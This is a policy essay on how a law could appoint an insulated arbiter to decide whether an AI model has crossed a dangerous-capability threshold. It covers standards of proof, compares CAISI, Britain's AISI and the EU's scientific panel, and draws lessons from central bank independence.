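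A model that succeeds in a test may still fail outside it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents get in the way, and few tasks penalise mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. These objections weaken a trigger such as "able to run a research programme" more than one based on attacking a standard test network, which is itself a fairly tidy task with a clear result.

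Borderline results will therefore be common, so the law needs a written standard of proof that sets how sure the arbiter must be and which side benefits from doubt. Because no estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust, the government would fail if it had to show that the model exceeded 40 hours, and OpenAI would fail if it had to show that the model did not. An arbiter should also be able to report that a case is unproven, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey, but this is not a finding that the model is dangerous.

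### From a test result to a probability

Suppose 5% of the models in some class cross the line, and a test flags 90% of those that do and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 50 cross the line, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. So of the 140 flagged models, only 45, or about 32%, have crossed the line. A flagged model is therefore still more likely to be below the line than above it.

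A second, independent test with the same error rates would flag about 40 of the 45 true cases and about 10 of the 95 false ones, raising the probability to about 81%. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, each positive result multiplies the odds by 90/10, or nine. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 9 to 19 after one positive, and reach 81 to 19 after two. A negative result divides the odds by nine, so one positive and one negative return the probability to 5%.

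The second test adds much less evidence if it shares the first one's faults. If half of the false alarms came from a flawed task that both teams used, two positives would mean only about a 44% chance that the model is over the line. The same applies to any arrangement in which several bodies must agree. Repeated testing can also be abused. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a model below the line has a 41% chance of at least one positive in five independent tests, so a leader could order five tests and publish only a positive result. A law could prevent this by fixing the number of tests beforehand and requiring the arbiter to report them all.

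The starting figure of 5% is a judgement, and starting from 20% instead would raise the probability after a single positive result to 69%. An arbiter might base its figure on the developer's previous models or on the trend across the industry, as METR did informally with GPT-5.6 Sol. The error rates are also hard to know, because measuring them requires models whose true abilities are already known. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and want any new standards body to state that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

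### How sure is sure enough

Say that an arbiter reports a probability *p* that a model crosses the line. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, meaning action against a model that has not crossed it, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, meaning a missed danger. If the government acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

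*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives the rule:

**act if *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Here is what the rule recommends for the model in the example:

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a wrongful action | Act above | After one positive (32%) | After two (81%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as high | 90% | Wait | Wait |
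| Equal | 50% | Wait | Act |
| Nine times as high | 10% | Act | Act |
| 99 times as high | 1% | Act | Act |

When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the rule matches the usual standard in American civil cases, "more likely than not". The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. That ratio would imply a cut-off of about 91%. In the table's last row, the cut-off is below the 5% starting figure, so the government should act before anyone has tested the model. Testing would then serve only to clear models, as in a licensing system.

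Experts can estimate parts of each harm, such as the sales a company would lose in a two-week shutdown or the damage from an attack on a power grid. But no experiment can show how much lost business is as bad as one death, or how much weight to give the harm to democracy when a government wrongly takes over a company whose owner supports the opposition. These are value judgements, and anyone who makes them in private can reach almost any decision from an honest finding. For example, a leader who wants to control Aldgate, the invented developer in the earlier example, would see little harm in a wrongful takeover.

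The value judgement can also affect the test itself. If Aldgate's testers lower the pass mark, they will catch more dangerous models but flag more harmless ones, so choosing the mark means deciding which mistake is worse. An arbiter could limit this effect by publishing its raw results and the probability at several pass marks.

C_FN and C_FP also depend on the power being used. C_FN is the harm that acting would have prevented, so it is small if the action would not contain the danger, for instance because thieves have already copied the weights. C_FP is low for a demand for documents and very high for a permanent takeover. In line with this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff on a government AI project should have to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would halt work, and that the reporting thresholds should be especially cautious while the science of testing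 is young.

### Whether legislators should decide beforehand

The best time to choose the cut-off is before anyone knows which company it will affect. A legislator who sets it at 80% for a takeover can't tell whether the first company to reach it will be a friend's or an opponent's, but a minister who sets it after seeing the test results knows which company will be affected. Legislators also answer to voters, which matters because choosing the cut-off is a value judgement. A published rule also lets developers plan.

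A rule about how probable an outcome must be does little, however, if the outcome is vaguely defined. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that OpenAI's proposed federal framework attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. The framework would have CAISI work with the developers to create measures of AI self-improvement, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous". Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate writing the standard from running the tests, and fund the writing only with money from outside the industry.

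The objection is that legislators can't foresee the case. Khan notes that a 2022 US law requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. AI tests go out of date much faster. If Congress had written METR's time horizon into law in January 2026, the government would have been arguing by June about a kind of cheating that the drafters had probably not considered. The harm from a mistake also varies, since a wrongful shutdown is much worse if hospitals depend on the model, and a missed danger is worse if the model is already on sale.

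These difficulties are a stronger reason to avoid freezing the test than to avoid fixing the standard of proof. Congress could set a cut-off for each power, higher for a takeover than for a short pause, and let the arbiter update the tests. Khan points out that American administrative law already requires public comment and a reasoned explanation when an agency changes a binding rule. Congress could also require that a new scoring rule apply only to models whose testing has not begun.

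A legislature would still have to consider the current quality of evidence when choosing the numbers. In the worked example, even two independent positive results would not satisfy a 90% standard, and real tests may well be less reliable than the invented ones. If a legislature set such a standard to protect companies from abuse, it might find that no honest arbiter could meet it, even for a model that had in fact crossed the threshold.

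## AI safety institutes and the EU's scientific panel as arbiters

The nearest existing candidates for an arbiter are bodies that governments set up to test models or give advice. America has CAISI and Britain has AISI. The European Union has a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. How easily a leader could bend or ignore their findings depends mostly on six things:

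| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | Scientific panel (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision, no statute | Executive decision, no statute | The AI Act and a 2025 regulation |
| Who chooses and removes the head | The administration | The government | The Commission, which appoints a chair after the members recommend one |
| Money and staff | About $15 million in 2026; under a third of AISI's staff | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical experts | No budget of its own; 60 experts with other jobs |
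| Access to models | Developers' consent | Developers' consent | None of its own; it can ask the Commission to demand information |
| Publication | The administration halted it in June 2026 | Regular, but no statute protects it | Commission staff publish its opinions, with exceptions |
| Legal effect of a finding | None | None | The AI Office must consider an alert, but may close it |

### CAISI

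The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk gives the date as 2023, while FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives it as late 2024. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress has never formally authorised it, so the administration can change CAISI's name and purpose by announcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in June 2025. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story.

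CAISI's directors have been no more secure. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reports that the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic was thought to be part of the reason. Burns had hardly had time to produce an unwelcome finding, so he was not removed for that. A government might reasonably worry about a former employee judging Anthropic's models, but Burns could have recused himself from Anthropic cases. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI. Anyone who takes the job now knows that the White House can remove them within days.

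Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the total at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Despite its small budget, the office has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

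CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that testing continued, but outsiders had lost one way of checking which companies had agreed to it. The order to stop publishing assessments came the next month, and by August members of Congress were asking why. For an arbiter, being barred from publishing is a more serious weakness than the small budget. A president who wanted to protect the invented developer Aldgate could keep the testers' report unpublished without having to alter it.

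Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had become more directly involved by November and that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics quoted in the story worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The second group may be right about an advisory office, since CAISI had little influence on the June orders against Anthropic. But an arbiter's finding is supposed to limit what the president can do, and it can't do that reliably if his staff supervise the people who write it.

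### AISI

The British government founded AISI in 2023 inside what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI is still a government office without a statute of its own. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it "a brilliant part of the British state" in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Its leaders are close to the government. Since September 2025 its interim director has been a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

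AISI has much more funding than CAISI. An opinion column in Mint, *AI oversight*, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times, probably because only Transformer counts CAISI's loan.

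AISI also has more influence than CAISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Ministers also use AISI's results. In a written statement to Parliament in September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend.

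Still, no law obliges anyone to act on what AISI finds. In his October speech, Narayan said the government would legislate wherever necessary and asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. But he has no statutory trigger for stopping a release. The government had only begun to explore the legal changes announced that day in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and most of them concern protecting essential services and reporting incidents and near misses.

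There is no public sign that ministers have pressed AISI to change a finding. This is only weak evidence that AISI would resist pressure as an arbiter, because ministers currently gain little from a false finding. If a positive finding allowed them to take over a company, they would have much more reason to interfere, and no statute would prevent this. Because Leung holds two jobs, she could also be helping to produce the finding while advising the prime minister on whether to put Aldgate under supervision. AISI's closeness to the government is part of why ministers listen to it, so making it independent might reduce the influence that makes it attractive as an arbiter.

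### The EU's scientific panel

The panel has firmer legal protection. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its rules. Members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. The European Commission may dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but sending an unwelcome alert is not among the listed grounds. This resembles for-cause protection, but it lasts only for a two-year term, after which the Commission decides whether to reappoint the member.

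Each member state may have at most three nationals on the scientific panel and should normally have at least one. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, says that member states pressed the Commission to accept these quotas when it needed their approval for the regulation. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert and would have chosen specialists in advanced models wherever they came from. The quotas may make the panel less expert, but they make it harder for any one government to fill it with loyalists.

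The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. It works as follows:

1. Some members come to suspect a model. The European Commission's *Article 90*, the official text of that part of the Act, allows an alert when the panel "has reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It also allows one when a model seems to meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk, such as high-impact capabilities.
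2. The members collect evidence. They can start on their own initiative, and can ask for hearings. To get documents from a developer, they need a rapporteur, a member officially appointed to lead the task, and the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.
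4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with the facts and its reasons.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it, so the decision can take longer.
6. The AI Office either closes the alert or begins to use its powers, after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

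The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a risk. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An alert may instead lead the Commission to classify a model as one with systemic risk, which brings duties such as reporting serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all this with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

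Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the panel cannot prevent an alert from being suppressed. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but not for closing an alert. It also does not list alerts among the things that Commission staff must publish. It does list "opinions", which might include alerts, but with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests. Members are also not paid for work on alerts that the AI Office did not request.

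The panel cannot prevent a false declaration, because the Commission does not need an alert to act. On 29 August the Commission sent developers its first formal demands for information, some about the safety and security of their models and others about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these demands without mentioning an alert. The panel therefore has a right to raise the alarm but no veto. "Reason to suspect" is a sensible standard of proof for raising an alarm, although it would be much too weak for a takeover.

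The panel does not seem to have used this right yet. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control and AI that improves itself, but no alert. The regulation does not clearly require alerts to be published, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the power to enforce them took effect. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. Applications to the panel closed that September, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel therefore existed for only the last two months before the enforcement power began. Nothing suggests that the Commission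 delayed on purpose, but a government that wanted to avoid findings could delay appointments deliberately. A law can guard against this by setting a deadline for appointments and specifying who fills the seats if it is missed.

### Whether writing an institute into law would insulate it

In the United States, the usual proposal for protecting CAISI is to establish it in statute. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both. Transformer reports that House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million.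 The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, went further. It would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and moved CAISI out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department. CAISI would have evaluated models, written voluntary standards and licensed private organisations to audit developers. Developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow its advice. Licensing would have given CAISI power over the auditors, and made control of CAISI more valuable to anyone who wanted to influence the auditors' findings.

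The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor, although Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses in November's elections and that Trahan had begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps to advance it without Obernolte.

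The argument for codifying CAISI in statute is that a president couldn't then abolish it by announcement. Obernolte told a hearing in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, and that the work needed a long-term mission. Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate CAISI from political influence, and that the stability might attract more talent. Listing CAISI's duties in the statute would also make it harder for a commerce secretary to end model testing quietly, since he would be ignoring an instruction from Congress.

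Codification alone would not oblige anyone to act on CAISI's findings. Transformer notes that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and neither bill would change that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that under the smaller bill CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". A basic statute would also leave CAISI open to some of the interference it has recently faced. It would probably have prevented the renamings, but it would have saved Burns's job only if it had limited the grounds for dismissal, and kept the assessments public only if it had required their publication. Neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentions such provisions in the bill. Authorising $20 million a year does not guarantee the money either, because Congress decides actual spending separately.

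Codification could make CAISI less suitable as an arbiter. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported codification at the January hearing but said that CAISI should focus on standards because that is what NIST does well. Obernolte, however, called its model evaluations essential. A statute that followed Kratsios's view would permanently protect an office that did little testing.

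The opposite approach is to give findings legal force without insulating the body that makes them. MeriTalk reports that under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, a developer could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This would give the NSA's advice great weight, but a president could also use it against Aldgate more effectively than he could use CAISI today. An arbiter needs both legal force and insulation. If Congress can pass only one at first, insulation is the safer choice, because an insulated institute can at least embarrass a leader by publishing findings that bind nobody, whereas a leader who controls an institute with binding findings can easily use them as pretexts.

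### The cost to voluntary access

Binding findings could make developers less willing to cooperate. Developers that let AISI test their models now get free help finding weaknesses, which they can fix before release. If AISI's findings could put a developer under government supervision, the company's lawyers would probably want to check every answer to the testers, and its engineers might stop mentioning problems that the testers had not asked about. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

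The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, earlier in 2026, AISI, which had no regulatory powers, had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly. The Commission, which was about to gain such powers, had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. The prospect of regulation may have put Anthropic off, but OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. Anthropic may also have had security worries, since the Commission's spokesman could not say which EU offices would receive access or how they would protect it.

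A law that creates a capability trigger can avoid some of this by making access compulsory. The Commission can now fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model, and Gottheimer's bill would require developers to give the NSA their models along with information about training and safety tests. Compulsion works less well for getting candid advice, because an official who can demand a model and its documents still cannot easily make an engineer volunteer the technique that makes the model perform at its best.

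Britain would risk more than America by appointing an arbiter, because the leading developers are American and could delay releasing models in Britain rather than submit to a British one. The US government also has a say. The Cabinet Office said in October that AISI was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The June export controls covered foreigners everywhere, so as written they would have applied to AISI's staff.

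Developers also have reasons to keep cooperating. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. After the June orders, a company might well prefer a predictable test by competent scientists, even a binding one, to a phone call from a cabinet secretary. The access an arbiter would lose probably depends on the powers its finding triggers. Few companies would stop talking to testers if a finding only allowed demands for documents, but many might if it allowed a permanent takeover.

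Separating voluntary research from binding tests could limit the loss. Each would have its own staff, and only a binding test could meet the trigger. This would be expensive, and CAISI could hardly staff two teams on $15 million a year. Researchers who found something alarming should still be able to report it, so the law could let them request a binding test without treating their own results as a finding, much as a qualified alert can lead to an evaluation by the Commission. A developer that was open with the researchers would then risk a compulsory test, but the government could not take over the company based on what it had volunteered.

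## Central banks: a narrow mandate, long terms and a public override

Elected leaders in many countries have given central banks the power to set interest rates, though they would like to set them themselves. Unlike AISI's or CAISI's findings, a central bank's rate decisions take effect without anyone else's consent, and the law protects the people who make them. Economists have spent four decades measuring the effects of this insulation from politics, so the evidence on what it achieves is unusually good.

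### Why governments give up interest rates

When interest rates fall, firms and households borrow and spend more, which lowers unemployment for a while and then raises inflation. The extra jobs appear only if the inflation is a surprise, because workers and firms that expect it raise wages and prices in advance. So a government that promises low inflation has a reason to break its promise as soon as people believe it. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977.

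Let π be inflation in per cent and πᵉ the inflation that people expect. Suppose that inflation does harm equal to π², and that each percentage point of surprise brings the government a benefit of 4. The government then wants to minimise

π² − 4(π − πᵉ)

The derivative, 2π − 4, is zero when π = 2, so the government chooses 2% inflation whatever people expect. If they expected zero, the benefit would be 8 and the harm 4. But people understand the government's incentives and expect 2%, so there is no surprise, and the country suffers the harm of 4 without any benefit. A binding promise of zero inflation would have avoided this. Good intentions alone would not help, because choosing zero when everyone expects 2% causes a slump with a harm of 8.

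One remedy is a fixed rule for the money supply. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that such a rule would not need an independent central bank, "just a technical institute to implement" it. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the example, an official who counts the harm double, as 2π², would choose 1% inflation. That official would also do less to soften a recession, so Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank can be too independent.

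### The protections, and how economists score them

The US Federal Reserve has most of the usual protections, which the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes. The president nominates its seven governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". One term ends every two years, so a president who fired nobody would fill only two seats in four years if every governor served a full term. Many leave early, which gives presidents more influence than the design suggests. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget and funds it from its own income, so Congress cannot punish it by cutting its funds, as it could with CAISI.

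By statute, the Federal Reserve's goals are maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Whether a stated goal makes a bank more or less independent depends on what "independent" means. Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose the aims of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach them. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government specified its goals. Similarly, the Treasury sets the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and the bank's Monetary Policy Committee decides the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter.

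An AI arbiter would be in much the same position if legislators set the capability threshold and the standard of proof, and the arbiter chose the tests. It would have instrument independence but not goal independence. If it could also decide which capabilities were dangerous, it would have both, and would be much harder to hold to account.

The best-known measure of formal independence comes from Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, who published it in 1992. They scored 16 features of each central bank's legal charter and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. The weights are unequal:

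| Group | Features | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the bank | 4 | 20% | A long term and protection from dismissal |
| Policy decisions | 3 | 15% | The bank has the final word in a dispute with the government |
| Objectives | 1 | 15% | Price stability comes first |
| Lending to the government | 8 | 50% | Strict limits on how much the state can borrow from the bank |

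A term of more than eight years scores 1 and a term of four years scores 0.25. Term length is one of four features of the head's position, each worth 5% of the total, so lengthening a four-year term to nine years would raise the bank's overall score by less than 0.04. CAISI's director would score zero on both term and dismissal.

The United States ranked fifth among 21 advanced economies for central bank independence, behind countries including Germany and Switzerland, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*. The chairman's short term and the central bank's multiple goals lowered its score. The Congressional Research Service warns that the law may not match what happens in practice. Cukierman and his colleagues tried to allow for this by also surveying central bank experts and measuring how often the bank's head changed.

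### Whether independence lowers inflation

Industrial countries faced the same oil shocks in the 1970s but had very different inflation rates. Consumer prices rose by an average of 4.9% a year in Germany and 5.0% in Switzerland, and by 11.4% in New Zealand and 12.6% in Britain, where the government controlled monetary policy. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries, using average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. There was little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence seemed to lower inflation without harming the wider economy.

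The averages may have hidden a loss of output. Debelle and Fischer found that when central banks were bringing inflation down, countries with more independent banks lost more output. In the early 1980s, the United States lost output worth about 1.8% of a year's GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell, while Germany lost about 3.6%. If the Bundesbank's famous independence had made its promises more believable, Germany should have lost less than the United States.

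A correlation across 16 countries also can't show whether central bank independence causes low inflation. Voters who dislike inflation may both elect governments that avoid it and support creating a bank to fight it. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, points more specifically to banks and other financial firms, which dislike inflation and lobby effectively against it. He argues that central banks have been most independent where the financial sector was strongest politically, and that a law granting independence will not hold inflation down for long unless some powerful group defends it. He tested this on 17 industrial countries and then added 15 developing ones. In many poorer countries, legal independence does not predict inflation, because some governments print money regardless of the statute.

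Later research has partly answered the objection about causation. Masciandaro and Romelli (2018), in *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil*, used independence scores that change as countries reform their laws, for 65 countries from 1972 to 2014, and still linked independence to lower inflation. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work*, argue that such reforms help most where politicians face moderate constraints, because leaders under weak constraints ignore the law and strong constraints leave less abuse to prevent. They also describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government that loses one way of serving its supporters turns to another. If an arbiter blocked an AI trigger, an American president could similarly turn to export controls.

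In *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), the economist Thomas Drechsel counted meetings and calls between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon, who wanted low rates before the 1972 election, had 160, and Bill Clinton had six. Drechsel estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would eventually raise prices by about 8% without raising output. The exact number is uncertain because the method relies heavily on one president and one chairman, but the study suggests that a leader can get his way without changing any law or firing anyone.

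The least encouraging finding for an AI arbiter comes from the Congressional Research Service's review of studies of rich countries. It concluded that limits on lending to the government seemed to drive the results, and that isolating the bank's board from politics had a negligible effect. A lending limit denies the government something it wants, whoever runs the bank. The nearest equivalent in an AI law would be a rule that the minister has no step-in power without a positive finding. On this evidence, such a rule might matter more than giving the scientists long terms, although they would still need protection from being told what to find.

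### Overrides that leave a public record

Britain, Canada and Australia all let the government overrule the central bank, provided that it does so openly.

| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Bank of England Act 1998, section 19 | Bank of Canada Act, section 14 | Reserve Bank Act 1959, section 11, as first passed |
| Who acts | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | The finance minister, with cabinet approval | The cabinet, on the treasurer's recommendation |
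| Condition | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" | A disagreement that survives consultation | A disagreement that survives consultation |
| Publicity | The Treasury lays the order before Parliament | The minister publishes the directive at once and sends it to Parliament | Parliament gets the order, the government's reasons and the bank's own statement |
| Limit | 28 days unless both houses approve; three months at most | A period stated in the directive | None |

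Canada adopted its directive after a dispute with James Coyne, who became governor of the Bank of Canada in 1955. Coyne kept credit tight while unemployment rose to about 7%. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, had told Parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, but in May 1961 he asked Coyne to resign, seven months before Coyne's term ended. The government's complaints included a pension increase that the bank's board had approved for Coyne. Coyne refused to resign and took his case to the newspapers. The House of Commons passed a bill declaring his office vacant, but the Senate rejected the bill after hearing his evidence. He then resigned.

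His successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted the post on the understanding that the bank was responsible for monetary policy, but that the government could overrule it with a public instruction, and that a governor who could not accept the instruction should resign. Parliament put the directive into law in 1967. Fleming had lacked this option and could change policy only by removing the governor, which gave him a reason to make an issue of the pension. An override can therefore protect a technical body by letting leaders disagree with it openly.

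No government has yet used any of the three powers. This may be because the publicity deters them, or because central bankers give way quietly before a dispute gets that far. Governments with an override can also face demands to use it. In September 2024 the Australian Greens asked the treasurer to force a rate cut in return for their votes on a bill to reform the bank. He refused, but Parliament kept an override when it passed the reforms that November.

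In a model by Susanne Lohmann, which Debelle and Fischer cite, the government can overrule the central bank but suffers a loss when it does. The bank therefore pays more attention to the government's wishes in a large crisis than in a small one, because only a large crisis would make an override worthwhile. A law on AI could make overrides easier or harder depending on which abuse it is meant to prevent. If the scientists find that a model from Aldgate, an invented developer, has crossed the line and the minister declines to act, it may be enough to require him to publish a signed statement of his reasons. If they find that it has not crossed the line and he wants to take over the company anyway, the British conditions are a better guide, with a vote in the legislature and a fixed end date. Even these would be weak if the minister's party controlled the legislature. He could also do lasting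 damage in three months, because a supervisor can copy a model's weights or drive away its engineers, whereas a central bank can reverse a bad interest rate at its next meeting.

### The campaign against the Federal Reserve

President Trump wants much lower interest rates so that the government and the public can borrow more cheaply, and he has at times asked for 1% or less. American law gives the president no power to direct rates, and his administration has instead put pressure on the people who set them.

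On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal agency that oversees housing finance, posted a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, the year before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later President Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he announced that he had fired her for cause. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denied the allegation, sued, and stayed in office under a court order.

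The Justice Department then opened a criminal investigation of the chairman, Jerome Powell, and subpoenaed the central bank. It ended the investigation in late April 2026, which removed a major obstacle to Senate confirmation of Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court rules against Donald Trump*). Powell stayed on as an ordinary governor. If Cook left, Trump could appoint her replacement and gain a majority on the board. Cook called the mortgage charge "a manufactured pretext" for punishing her votes on interest rates.

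On 29 June the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the Fed governor stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause to remove her. Mueller (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* that Trump called the decision "strictly procedural" and promised to act again.

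In August the White House told Cook that the president was again considering dismissing her. On 7 October he announced a "committee of inquiry" to hear the case. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) lists its members as Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the employment discrimination agency; and Keith Sonderling, the acting head of the government ethics office. Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, says that Hassett has prejudged the matter in public comments. He also objects that Cook would have to hand over her documents immediately but would see the White House's only seven days before the hearing, as CBS News reported in *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. The White House has not told him what legal standard of "cause" the committee will apply.

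Cook declined in November to take part, and officials have warned that the committee may draw "adverse inferences" from her absence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Both sides have asked the judge to pause the lawsuit until the process ends, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). In early December, the closed hearing was still scheduled for the 14th.

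Whether or not the allegations about Cook's mortgages are true, the case shows a weakness in for-cause protection. A leader who cannot dismiss someone over a policy disagreement will look for a personal fault instead, and almost anyone with a long financial history may have one. The scientists on an AI arbiter's board would probably have shares, consulting contracts and former employers in the industry. A law could limit this risk by requiring checks on such matters before appointment and by sending later accusations to judges instead of the leader's own staff.

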